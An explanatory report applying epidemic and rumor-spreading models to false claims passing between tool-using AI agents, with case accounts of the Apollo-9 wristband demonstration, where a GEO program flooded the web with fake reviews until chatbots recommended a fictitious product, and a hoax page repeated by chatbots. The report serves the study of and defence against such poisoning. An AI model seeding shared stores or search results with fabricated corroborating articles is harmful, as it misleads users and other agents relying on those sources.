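# Epidemic models of false claims spreading through networks of tool-using AI agents

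## How a false claim can spread among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools to search the web, read and write files, run programs and send messages. When agents read what other agents write, a false claim can pass from one to the next. After a few such steps, an agent may find the claim in several sources that look independent but all trace back to one. Researchers who study this process borrow much of their mathematics from epidemiology, where the central question is under what conditions an infection spreads or dies out.

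### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV ran a segment about a fictitious smart wristband during its yearly consumer-rights gala. The fullest account is CCTV's own text, which Huanqiu reprinted as *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”* (roughly, "3·15 gala: AI models 'poisoned'"). An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping platform. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, which means getting a client's material into chatbots' answers. The insider made up a product called the Apollo-9 and entered absurd specifications such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented user feedback and a made-up rating that ranked the wristband first in its industry, and posted two of them through accounts the insider had ready.

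Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model praised its health monitoring, repeated the claim about quantum entanglement, and concluded that the device would suit older users and health enthusiasts. It drew this answer from one of the articles published that morning.

That question named the product. Getting AI models to recommend the wristband to someone who had never heard of it took more work. Eleven articles went out over three days, eight posing as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a user's review. When the insider then asked for a smart health wristband, two AI models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. The insider explained that the method is to supply enough articles from enough angles for a model to cross-check them against one another. But all eleven came from one person using one program, so cross-checking them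 could not confirm their claims.

Other reports differ in the details. According to Cheng (2026), *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, in China Daily, CCTV's reporters invented the product and the two models recommended it within hours. CCTV's text is closer to the event and probably more accurate. The South China Morning Post, as relayed in TechRepublic's *China Probe*, also reported that the broadcast did not name the two chatbots. ByteDance told the press that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said that similar techniques had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement does not rule out that Qwen repeated false claims, because a model can reason correctly from a false article and still reach a false conclusion.

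The insider staged the wristband demonstration at CCTV's request, so it does not show how often real sellers succeed. But companies do sell this kind of service. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about 520 to 4,765 US dollars) for three months, and one provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients within a year. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that chatbots still recommended the Apollo-9 to some users a day after CCTV exposed the claim, though most were giving corrected answers by 19 March.

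The trick also works without paid software. In February 2026 a BBC journalist published a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the journalist first. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist as saying that the page took twenty minutes to write and that leading chatbots were repeating its claims in less than a day. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the systems that repeated the claims. Nobody else had written about the subject of either hoax, so the search found no other source to contradict them.

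In both cases, as far as the reports show, the claim went from a web page to a chatbot to a human reader and stopped there. No chatbot wrote its own review of the Apollo-9 for other chatbots to find, though an agent with permission to publish could have done so.

### Three routes from one agent to another

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent repeatedly plans, acts through a tool and reads the result, and how agents in a group also exchange messages and hand work to one another. Whatever comes back at each step is added to the model's input as text, which another agent may have written.

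A false claim spreads most directly through messages between agents. For example, a research agent sends a writing agent the false claim that a battery lasts forty days, and the writing agent puts the figure in its draft. The communication graph shows which agents receive each agent's output, and a claim sent by message can spread only along the graph's links.

False claims can also spread through a shared store, which is any memory, document collection or set of web pages that several agents read and write. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the wristband as its motivating example and describes a test environment with both kinds of link. The agents send messages to neighbours, keep private memories, and search a simulated web to which they can add articles. An agent that accepts a claim publishes a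 supporting article, which the next agent to search may retrieve as evidence. Write-back is the step in which an agent stores or publishes what it concluded. The writer and the reader don't need to be linked in the communication graph, and a page can keep misleading readers long after its author has finished.

False claims spread most slowly through training data. Developers train models partly on text that other models produced, and a false statement in that text can end up in the new model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model then repeats the statement without drawing on a document, and every agent that runs on the model may carry it from the start. Schneier's title attributes the hot-dog hoax to training data, but the hoax appeared in answers in less than a day, which suggests web search. The Apollo-9 also reached the model through search, since the model's answer drew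 on the article itself.

### Claims, instructions and honest mistakes

In this report, a false claim is a single checkable statement that is untrue, such as "The Apollo-9 has a quantum-entanglement sensor." It differs from a malicious instruction, which is text hidden in a page or message and meant to make an agent do something, such as send a file to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An instruction can include an order to copy itself into the agent's next message, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on text that replicates between agents in this way. A false claim contains no such order, so it spreads only when an agent finds it useful enough to repeat.

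Writers on the subject often confuse false claims with hidden instructions. China Media Project describes AI poisoning as embedding hidden instructions, yet nothing in CCTV's text suggests that the Apollo-9 articles contained any; they made false claims. The difference matters for defence because a developer can try to make an agent ignore every instruction it finds on a web page, but the agent usually opened the page to collect statements, so it can't ignore all of those as well.

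False claims also differ in how they begin. Some are planted, like the wristband claim. Others start as mistakes, as when an agent misreads a table or fills a gap with a plausible number. For this reason, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, separate ordinary factual errors from attacks, though they acknowledge that attacks have shown how a channel can amplify a failure once it gets in. Yu and colleagues divide their agents into fabricators, which are instructed to promote a claim, and honest agents, which have no such instruction. "Honest" describes only the agent's role, so an honest agent can still accept the claim and pass it on in good faith.

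How often agents make a first error is a separate question from how far that error spreads. Wu and colleagues make this point about unsafe strategies, since an agent that would rarely invent a forbidden shortcut may still follow one presented to it as established work. Likewise, an agent that would never make up the Apollo-9 may repeat it from a search result, and from then on the claim's origin makes little difference to the next reader. An honest mistake usually enters once and then either spreads by itself or disappears, whereas someone planting a claim can keep reintroducing it. One GEO provider told CCTV that AI models update their algorithms every week, so the company has to keep feeding them articles.

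### The SIR model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the theory behind the standard epidemic model in 1927, and set its curve against the weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, a graph that *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* reproduces. In its simplest form the model divides a population into three groups: the susceptible, who have not caught the disease, the infected, who can pass it on, and the recovered, who are immune. Write s, i and r for the fractions of the population in each group, so that s + i + r = 1. They change over time as follows:

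ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Here β is the rate at which one infected individual makes contacts close enough to infect, and γ is the rate at which infected individuals recover, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The product si comes from assuming that everyone mixes with everyone else at random. The other assumptions are that recovery brings complete immunity and that nobody enters or leaves the population (Britton, 2009, *Stochastic epidemic models*).

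The threshold comes straight out of the middle equation, which one can rewrite as di/dt = i(βs − γ). At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, s is close to 1, and the infected fraction grows only if β is larger than γ. The ratio

R0 = β/γ

is the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes in a population where almost everyone else is still susceptible. Above 1 the infection takes off, and below 1 it shrinks. Britton starts two outbreaks with 1% of the population infected. With R0 = 1.5, 58.3% eventually catch the disease. With R0 = 0.5, only a further 0.9% do. Rough arithmetic shows why the second figure is so small: each case leads to half a case, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the whole series about doubles the 1% that began it.

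An outbreak above the threshold also comes to an end, and one can work out how many people it spares. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time and leaves ds/dr = −R0·s, so s falls exponentially as r rises: s = exp(−R0·r), if almost everyone was susceptible to begin with. When the outbreak is over nobody is infected, which means r = 1 − s. Substituting gives the final-size equation, where s now stands for the fraction never infected:

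s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

The left side is the share that escaped infection, and the right side is the chance of escaping infection from all those infected combined. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* notes that Kermack and McKendrick derived this relation without writing R0 explicitly.

When R0 = 2, s = 1 solves the equation, as it does for any R0, and describes an outbreak that never happened. The other solution can be found by starting with a guess of s = 0.2. The right side is then exp(−1.6), or 0.202, and substituting that back in gives 0.203, where the value settles. So about 20% of the population never catch the infection, and about 80% do. The number of current infections stops growing much earlier, when s has fallen to 1/R0, here one half, because from then on each case causes less than one new case on average. But about 15% of the population are infected at that point,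 and the infection spreads from them to another 30% before the outbreak ends.

In the SIR model, an outbreak can stay small even when R0 exceeds 1. At R0 = 1.1, it infects about 18% of the network. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026), which applies SIR to human users of social media, objects that the model predicts near-universal exposure whenever R0 exceeds 1, while real misinformation often spreads slowly and incompletely. The 18% result contradicts that account of the model, and a rumor that reaches a fifth of a network and stops is not by itself evidence against it.

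Small outbreaks also depend on luck. Britton shows that if a single individual starts the infection and recovery happens at a constant rate, the chain dies out early with probability 1/R0, even above the threshold. In 10,000 simulated outbreaks among 1,000 individuals with R0 = 1.5, 67.8% died out early, close to the predicted 66.7%. So we can learn little about a system from one run in which a false claim fails to spread.

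### What infection, contact and recovery mean for agents

None of these terms has an obvious counterpart in a network of agents, and the choice of counterpart affects the answer.

"Infected" can mean that an agent has received the claim or that it has accepted it. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which uses an SIR model to spread an extremist narrative through a network of agents, counts an agent as infected once the narrative has reached it. At each step, an infected agent infects each susceptible neighbour with probability 0.45 and recovers with probability 0.1. It therefore infects roughly nine in ten of its susceptible neighbours before it recovers, so wide spread is almost an assumption of the model. This may be a reasonable way to decide which agents see a message, but it can't be used to predict which of them would accept it.

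For false claims it makes more sense to separate exposure, the claim's arrival in an agent's input, from adoption, in which the agent asserts the claim or relies on it, and to count only adoption as infection. Niu and colleagues do this with four states. A susceptible agent has neither the claim nor a correction in its active record; an exposed agent has received the claim and not repeated it; an infectious agent asserts it, uses it or sends it on as true; and a corrected agent explicitly rejects it and still has the evidence at hand. They assign the states from the agents' messages, so nobody has to settle what a language model "really" believes. (The extra waiting stage does not spoil the final-size equation, which also holds when there is a delay before infected individuals become infectious, according to *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe*.)

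Contact then means exposure to a claim, and the transmission rate β has two factors: how often an adopted claim reaches another agent, and how likely that agent is to adopt it. The first depends mostly on the system's design and the second mostly on the model and the claim, so two networks with the same β may need different repairs. Random mixing is also a poor description of most agent systems. For example, a hundred agents may read a log written by one agent that never reads anything they write. When a claim spreads through a shared store, the agent that wrote it there may have dropped it or stopped running by the time another agent reads it.

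Recovery is the hardest part of the epidemic model to apply to AI agents. An agent might keep the claim but stop passing it on, which rumor models call stifling. It might receive a correction and reject the claim. Or it might lose the claim when its session ends and its working text disappears. The basic SIR model treats all of these as one event followed by permanent immunity, and *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* adopts the same rule for agents that recover. There is little reason to expect permanent immunity in an agent that has merely forgotten the claim. Wu and colleagues state that their account does not require lasting immunity, and Niu and colleagues return a corrected agent to the susceptible state once it loses the correction.

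Suppose agents become susceptible again as soon as they recover. Then s = 1 − i, the infected fraction follows di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi, and it stops changing at i = 1 − 1/R0. With R0 = 2, the claim settles at half of the agents, and in a large network it can stay at that level indefinitely. If recovery gave lasting immunity, a claim with the same R0 would pass through about 80% of the agents and then die out.

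## Rumor models and the role of stifling

In the SIR model, an infected individual recovers after a while no matter whom it meets. But people often stop telling a story because their listeners have already heard it. Rumor models include this effect, which makes a rumor start quite differently from an epidemic, even when both end up reaching the same number of people.

### Ignorants, spreaders and stiflers

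In 1964, Goffman and Newill pointed out in *Nature* that information spreads in a way analogous to disease. Daley and Kendall (1964) replied in the same journal, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, that the analogy can mislead. Rumor models can make different assumptions about what causes the spreading to grow and die down, and even their broad results may differ from those for epidemics. Daley and Kendall published their full model a year later.

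The Daley–Kendall model divides people into ignorants, who have not heard the rumor; spreaders, who pass it on; and stiflers, who know it but no longer pass it on. People meet in pairs at random. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets a stifler learns that the rumor is already known and becomes a stifler. If two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

In 1973 Maki and Thompson published a simpler version, in which contacts have a direction, like phone calls. A spreader who calls an ignorant creates a new spreader. A spreader who calls anyone else becomes a stifler, and the person called does not change. According to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (Ben-Ari, Lebensztayn and Santos, 2025), Maki and Thompson mentioned that others had studied rumors but did not cite Daley and Kendall.

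In a large population, the Daley–Kendall and Maki–Thompson models behave almost identically. A meeting between two spreaders silences both in the Daley–Kendall model, but there are half as many pairs of spreaders as possible calls from one spreader to another, so spreaders fall silent at the same average rate. Only the random variation between runs differs. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (Rada, Coletti and colleagues, 2020) gives variances for both models. For a population of 1,000, these imply that the number of people who never hear the rumor has a standard deviation of about 17 in the Maki–Thompson model and 18 in the Daley–Kendall model.

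### The share who never hear the rumor

Write x, y and z for the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, so that x + y + z = 1. Let b be the rate at which a spreader's calls turn ignorants into spreaders, and a the rate at which calls to people who already know turn the caller into a stifler. Then

dx/dt = −bxy

dy/dt = bxy − ay(1 − x)

dz/dt = ay(1 − x)

These equations differ from those of the SIR model only in the rate at which spreading stops, which here also depends on 1 − x, the fraction of people who already know the rumor.

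Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dy/dx = −(1 + a/b) + (a/b)/x

At the start almost everyone is ignorant, so x = 1 and y = 0. Integrating from there gives

y = (1 + a/b)(1 − x) + (a/b) ln x

The rumor ends when no spreaders are left. Setting y = 0 and multiplying by b/a gives ln x = −(1 + b/a)(1 − x), or

x = exp(−(1 + b/a)(1 − x))

where x is now the fraction who never hear the rumor. If a = b, this becomes x = exp(−2(1 − x)), which is the final-size equation of an SIR epidemic with R0 = 2. The solution is therefore the same, about 0.203, and the rumor misses a fifth of the population.

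Maki and Thompson's own figure was 0.238. Ben-Ari and colleagues attribute it to an approximate method, which Sudbury corrected in a 1985 proof. Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with General Initial Conditions*, attribute it to a typographical error and note that several later papers repeated the incorrect figure.

When spreaders lose interest more slowly, the rumor reaches nearly everyone. Moreno, Nekovee and Pacheco (2004), in *Dynamics of Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*, compared the equation with simulations on a network of 10,000 nodes with an average of six contacts each. When the spreading and stifling rates were equal (a = b), the rumor reached 79.7% of nodes according to the equation and 81.3% in the simulations. Halving the stifling rate raised its reach to 94.0% in the equation and 96.2% in the simulations.

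The rumor with a = b peaks at twice the level of the SIR epidemic with R0 = 2, although both reach the same share of people. Infected individuals recover from the start, while early spreaders of a rumor have almost nobody to discourage them. The number of spreaders is greatest when x = 1/2, where the formula for y gives 1 − ln 2, or about 31% of the population. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025) prove in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* that this limit holds for both the Daley–Kendall and the Maki–Thompson models.

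### Why there is no threshold

Stifling is weak until enough people know the rumor, so the model also has no threshold. At the start x is close to 1, so the stifling term ay(1 − x) nearly vanishes and the number of spreaders grows at rate b, however large a is. In the final-size equation, the factor 1 + b/a takes the place of R0, and it is larger than 1 whenever b is larger than zero.

The factor 1 + b/a is not a reproduction number, though, because a spreader in this model keeps spreading the rumor for as long as it stays rare. In a very large population, the number of new spreaders that one spreader creates therefore has no upper limit.

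Such a rumor hardly ever dies out early by chance. In a population of 1,000 with a = b, the first call always reaches an ignorant, so there are then two spreaders. The rumor ends there only if each spreader's next call is to the other. Each call has a 1 in 999 chance of doing so, which makes the chance of both about one in a million. An SIR outbreak, by contrast, often dies out early even when R0 exceeds 1.

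A rumor can stay small even without an epidemic threshold. If b is a tenth of a, the rumor reaches about 18% of the population, the same share as an SIR outbreak with R0 = 1.1. As b falls further, the rumor's reach shrinks smoothly towards zero.

A rumor can also fail to grow because too many people already know it and keep quiet. The number of spreaders rises only while bx > a(1 − x), so when a = b, more than half the population must be ignorant. Belen and Pearce also analyze other starting points. If nearly everyone begins as a spreader, 37% of the few remaining ignorants never hear the rumor, because the spreaders mostly call one another and fall silent after about one call each.

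These results depend on random mixing. In a sparse network, stifling works from the start, because each new spreader has at least one neighbour who already knows the rumor, the one who passed it on. In *Critical behavior of stochastic rumors on the one-dimensional integer lattice*, Marić, Minić and Rodriguez (2026) prove that the Maki–Thompson rumor always dies out if people stand in an infinite line and talk only to their immediate neighbours. A spreader at the edge of the rumor has an informed neighbour behind and an ignorant one ahead, so the rumor moves forward with probability b/(a + b) and otherwise stops on that side for good. On average it reaches 2(1 + b/a) people, which is only 12 even if b is five times a.

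A rumor has more paths to spread along in a branching network. Puerres, Junior and Rodriguez (2025), in *Critical thresholds in stochastic rumors on trees*, study infinite trees, which are networks without loops. In their model, each person who hears the rumor becomes a spreader with probability p and a stifler otherwise, and spreading and stifling happen at equal rates. By their formula, the threshold for p is about 82% when everyone has four neighbours and about 35% when everyone has eleven. The finding that rumors have no threshold is therefore a poor guide to systems where each agent talks to only a few others.

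### Two kinds of forgetting

People may also stop passing on a rumor because they forget it or get bored, whoever they talk to. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, add this to the Maki–Thompson model. Let d be the rate at which a spreader stops spontaneously and becomes a stifler. The equation for spreaders becomes

dy/dt = bxy − ay(1 − x) − dy

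At the start this is roughly (b − d)y, so the rumor grows only if b is larger than d. The model therefore has a threshold again, and its reproduction number is b/d, just as it was β/γ in the SIR model. The stifling rate a does not affect this number, because stifling requires a spreader to meet someone who already knows the rumor, and few agents do at first. Forgetting requires no such meeting, so it slows the rumor from the start.

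Stifling still affects how far the rumor spreads. The factor in the final-size equation is now (a + b)/(a + d). If b is twice d, the factor without stifling is 2 and the rumor reaches 80% of people. If stifling happens at the same rate as spreading (a = b), the factor falls to 4/3 and the reach to about 45%. More stifling would reduce the reach further, but no amount of it would bring a rumor with b > d below the threshold.

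Nekovee and colleagues also ran the model on networks of a million nodes. In networks where a few hubs have very many contacts, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Hubs always speed up the early spread of a rumor. But when stifling is the only thing that stops spreaders, the rumor ultimately reaches fewer people than in a random network with the same average number of contacts. A hub that hears the rumor spreads it quickly, soon contacts people who already know it, and then stops spreading it, which blocks the routes that pass through the hub.

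In that model, people who "forget" a rumor can never take it up again. Marić and colleagues instead return both spreaders and stiflers to ignorance, so that they can hear the rumor anew. With random mixing, the threshold is still b/d = 1, whatever the stifling rate, but above it the rumor can last indefinitely. On the line, the rumor always dies out without forgetting, but this kind of forgetting lets it survive if b is large enough. In their simulations without stifling, b has to exceed about 1.65 times the forgetting rate. When stifling occurs at half the forgetting rate, they estimate from a curve fitted to the simulations that the threshold is about ten times the forgetting rate.

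When stiflers and spreaders forget a rumor, they become new listeners for it. An agent forgets in this way when its session ends, and the next message can start it spreading the rumor again.

### Keeping copies of a database in step

Engineers have used rumor models to spread information on purpose. In the 1980s, several hundred servers on Xerox's internal network held copies of a directory that translated names into machine addresses, and every change had to reach all the copies. The existing method compared copies at night and, when two disagreed, mailed the correct value to every server. For a part of the directory held on 300 servers, this could generate 90,000 messages in one night, far more than the network could carry.

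Demers, Gealy and colleagues (1989), in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*, a report that first appeared as a conference paper in 1987, describe an alternative that they call rumor mongering. A server with a new update sends it to other servers at random. Whenever the recipient already has the update, the sender stops with probability 1/k. In the notation used above, b/a = k, so the residue, the fraction s of servers that never receive the update, solves

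s = exp(−(k + 1)(1 − s))

About 20% of the servers miss the update at k = 1, and about 6% miss it at k = 2. Engineers, unlike epidemiologists, can choose k.

They can also choose the stopping rule. With feedback, the recipient reports whether it already had the update, and the sender can stop only if it did. A blind sender can stop after any message. Either kind of sender can use a coin, stopping with probability 1/k after each message that allows it to stop, or a counter, stopping after k such messages. The table shows the percentage of servers that the update misses. The two right-hand columns come from simulations of 1,000 servers by Demers and colleagues.

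| k | Feedback and coin (formula) | Feedback and counter (simulation) | Blind and coin (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 96% |
| 2 | 6% | 3.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.36% | 2.1% |

The blind sender with a coin is the SIR model with R0 = k. At k = 1 it is at the epidemic threshold, and the update reaches almost no servers. At k = 2 it misses 20% of servers, the same share as the feedback formula at k = 1. Throughout the table, the blind sender needs a k one higher than the feedback sender to miss the same share. Feedback therefore makes a rumor spread further for the same k, because it keeps senders from stopping while most recipients still lack the update. An agent that posts a claim and never learns who already had it is a blind sender.

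The stopping rules differ in speed, but they all give the same trade-off between messages sent and servers missed. If servers send an average of m messages each to random recipients, the probability that a given server receives none of them is close to exp(−m). The simulations fit this well. With feedback and a counter at k = 2, each server sent 3.3 messages on average, for which the formula gives exp(−3.3), or 3.7%.

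Pulling reaches more servers than pushing. In a pull system, each server regularly asks a randomly chosen server for its updates. At 4.5 messages per server, pushing missed 1.1% of the servers in the simulations and pulling missed 0.058%. Late in a push, messages are likely to reach servers that already have the update, while in a pull system the servers without it keep asking. An agent that searches a shared store pulls in much the same way, though it asks about a topic and takes whatever the search returns.

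### Deleted records that come back

Even a good stopping rule can leave some copies out of date, so Demers and colleagues recommend backing up rumor mongering with anti-entropy. Each server periodically picks another, and the two compare their whole databases and keep the newer version of any record that differs. No server becomes a stifler in this process, and every update eventually reaches every copy.

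This thoroughness causes trouble when records are deleted. If an administrator removes a record from one server, the next comparison with a server that still has it copies the old record back.

Servers can delete an item across the network by spreading a death certificate, which records when the item was deleted, in the same way as any other update. When a server has both the certificate and an older copy of the item, it removes the copy. Servers can't keep every certificate forever, but if they discard certificates after 30 days, a server that has been offline for longer can bring the item back.

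Demers and colleagues propose that most servers discard an old certificate while a few randomly chosen ones keep a dormant copy. If the deleted item reappears and meets a dormant certificate, the certificate becomes active and spreads through the network again. They compare this to an immune reaction and estimate that it would extend the protection from 30 days to several years without using more storage.

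Death certificates would be harder to use against a false claim. They depend on every copy of an item having the same name and on the latest timestamp winning. An agent that reads the claim and writes it down again produces a new sentence with a new date. Under the database's rules, this is indistinguishable from a legitimate decision to restore the item, and Demers and colleagues designed reawakened certificates not to cancel such decisions. A death certificate for the Apollo-9 quantum-entanglement claim would have to match the claim in any wording and override articles written after the certificate was issued.

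### When repetition looks like confirmation

In the Daley–Kendall and Maki–Thompson models, a spreader loses interest in telling a rumor after finding that others know it. This is plausible for gossip, because people enjoy telling others something new. Agents have no such motive unless a developer gives them one. An agent that answers a question about battery life includes the figure because someone asked, regardless of how many other agents have already heard it.

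Stifling requires an agent to find out that the recipient already has the claim, which can't happen in a pipeline where each agent hands its work to the next and gets no reply. The agent must also recognise the claim in different words, treat the match as a reason to stop repeating it, and keep to that decision after its session ends. A developer can build in some of this, for example by blocking duplicate entries in a shared log. But a duplicate check blocks repeats of true claims as well as false ones, and it leaves the first copy in the log.

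Hearing a claim again can also make it more convincing. *CogBias* (2026), which measures biases in language models, summarises evidence that people judge repeated statements to be truer even when they know them to be false. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), repetition raised the truth ratings given by the language model Gemma-3-4b-it but not those given by GPT-5-nano. An agent may also have a sensible reason to count repetitions, since agreement between independent sources is evidence, and the eleven articles about the Apollo-9 exploited this reasoning.

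Rada and colleagues studied a model in which people start spreading a rumor only after hearing it k times, then stop as in the Maki–Thompson model. If one hearing is enough, about 20% of people never hear the rumor and 80% spread it at some point. If it takes two hearings, only 12% never hear it, but the share who spread it drops to 63%. With three, the figures are 7% and 50%. More people hear the rumor when it is harder to believe, because a spreader who calls someone still undecided keeps calling others. Someone who measured only exposure would conclude that the rumor was doing better, even though fewer people were spreading it.

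In that model, a stifler never resumes spreading a claim. An agent might, if the claim came back to it from what seemed to be another source. Suppose a research agent reports that a battery lasts forty days, stops repeating the claim, and later finds the figure in a writing agent's draft. It may take the draft as confirmation and repeat the claim with more confidence.

A small change to the Maki–Thompson equations shows how this could keep a rumor going. In the modified model, a spreader's calls still silence the caller at rate a, but they also turn stiflers back into spreaders at rate c. If c is larger than a, the rumor no longer dies out. Everyone eventually hears it, after which the fraction of agents spreading it, y, follows dy/dt = y(c(1 − y) − a) and settles at 1 − a/c. If c is twice a, half of the agents are asserting the claim at any time, indefinitely, although none of them has forgotten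 anything and no one has planted the claim again. Which rate is larger will depend a good deal on whether an agent can tell that the draft got its figure from the agent's own report.

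## How an agent comes to adopt a claim

To predict how far a false claim will spread, an epidemic model needs the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading it. Measuring this probability requires a definition of adoption and an estimate of what the agent would have done without the claim.

### Recognising adoption

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for each form of adoption, asserting a claim and relying on it. An agent asserts a claim if its output logically entails the claim, and relies on a claim if its conclusion would fail without the claim in its input. Quoting or rejecting a claim does not count as adopting it.

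A program that searches an agent's writing for the exact words of a claim can misjudge whether the agent has adopted it. Suppose a writing agent has read that a battery lasts forty days, and the program searches for "forty days". The program misses the adoption if the agent writes that the battery "runs for nearly six weeks", or if it tells hikers to leave the charger at home for a month, which relies on the claim without mentioning battery life. If the agent rejects the claim by writing "one review says forty days, but the maker's own figure is four", the program wrongly counts it as adopted.

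Reliance is the hardest to detect. An experimenter can rerun the agent on the same input without the claim and see whether the conclusion changes, but this takes many runs because language models choose their words partly at random. Entailment is easier to judge, but it shows only that the agent asserts the claim. A model that often makes the same mistake on its own will also assert the claim.

### Simple and complex contagion

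An agent may meet the same claim several times. In simple contagion, each exposure has an independent chance b of leading to adoption. The agent escapes all of j exposures with probability (1 − b)^j, so it adopts with probability

1 − (1 − b)^j

With b = 0.3, this gives 0.30 after one exposure, 0.51 after two and 0.66 after three. Each exposure adds less than the one before. Xie and colleagues use a formula of this kind in their model of agent networks, and it fits their data well. But they compared it only with another formula that also treats exposures as independent, so the good fit does not rule out that agents respond to agreement among their neighbours.

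In complex contagion, adoption depends on agreement among neighbours. Duncan Watts published a model in 2002 in which people adopt something once a certain fraction of their neighbours have adopted it. Damon Centola and Michael Macy contrasted complex contagion with simple contagion in 2007. Adoption is unlikely below the threshold and likely above it. In a less abrupt version, the probability of adoption follows an S-shaped curve, and a later exposure raises it more than the first. According to *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), gossip and job advice spread by simple contagion, while behaviour that involves sacrifice or risk tends to need support from several people.

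The two kinds of contagion spread best on different networks. Consider a large ring in which each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on each side and adopts a claim once two of its neighbours have. If two adjacent agents start with the claim, the agent beside them is linked to both and adopts it. The next agent then also has two neighbours with the claim, and so on around the ring. If each agent instead has four links to random agents, the two starting agents will rarely share a neighbour, so usually no other agent has two neighbours with the claim, and it stops spreading.

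In simple contagion, a claim spreads more easily with the random links. Each new adopter has up to three neighbours who have not heard the claim, compared with at most two on the ring, and a single link can carry it to a distant part of the network. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) notes that such long-range links can be useless in complex contagion, because each delivers only one exposure and an agent needs several. Complex contagion needs what *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) calls wide bridges, groups of links that supply enough reinforcement at every step.

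### Which curve do agents follow?

Several experimenters have measured the curve for language models by telling an agent how many of its peers agree. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found S-shaped curves with very different thresholds. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so when only a minority disagreed.

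Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, also found S-shaped curves. They told two small models how many of ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether the models accepted it too. The less plausible the forecast, the more peers it took to persuade the models. They then placed 30 agents in networks and chose forecasts that could plausibly either spread or die out. With the model Qwen2.5-3B, the forecast reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones, as complex contagion predicts.

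However, the standard prompt in that experiment told the agent: "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". This comes close to telling the agent to behave like a threshold model. When Banerjee and Moghaddas described the agent as credulous, it accepted the claim after a single peer did, and when they described it as hardened, it rejected the claim no matter how many peers accepted it. The S-shaped curve may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the language model.

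The number of peers who have shared a post matters, as well as the fraction. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whether they would share political posts. If 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content could also change the kind of contagion, since one contact was usually enough to spread a slogan about gun rights. An agent that followed three accounts, one of which had shared the post, passed on that slogan 82% of the time and the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

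Baumann and Starnini told their agents to maximise engagement, and an agent can share a post for that reason without relying on what it asserts. All three experiments also gave the agent a summary of its peers' positions. An agent at work is more likely to read the claim in one message, and again an hour later in a document with different supporting details. (For records that an agent retrieves from a shared store, the corresponding curve is the copy function, the probability of asserting the claim given the fraction of records that assert it.)

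### Honest agents with false information

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of adoption between agents. Some of the agents read a false passage before a debate, with no warning that it may be false, and none of them tries to deceive the others.

The questions came from three existing datasets: WinoGrande (common sense), ETHICS (moral judgment) and Complex Web Questions, or CWQ (facts that take several steps to find). For each of 1,142 questions, the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement pointing to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles such as rumor, satire and propaganda. Becker and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 itself, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

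The researchers first gave the passages to single agents. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler lowered it by at most 6 points, except in one case where it fell by 19, so extra text alone did not cause the drop from false passages. The style of the passages made little difference.

In the main experiment, three agents running on the same model debated each question, and none, one, two or all of them had read the false passage. Becker and colleagues used two decision rules. Under voting, the agents voted after the third turn and continued for up to two more turns if they tied. Under consensus, the group's answer was the last speaker's answer in the final turn. For comparison, three copies of the model, with the same number misinformed, answered separately, and the majority answer counted as the result.

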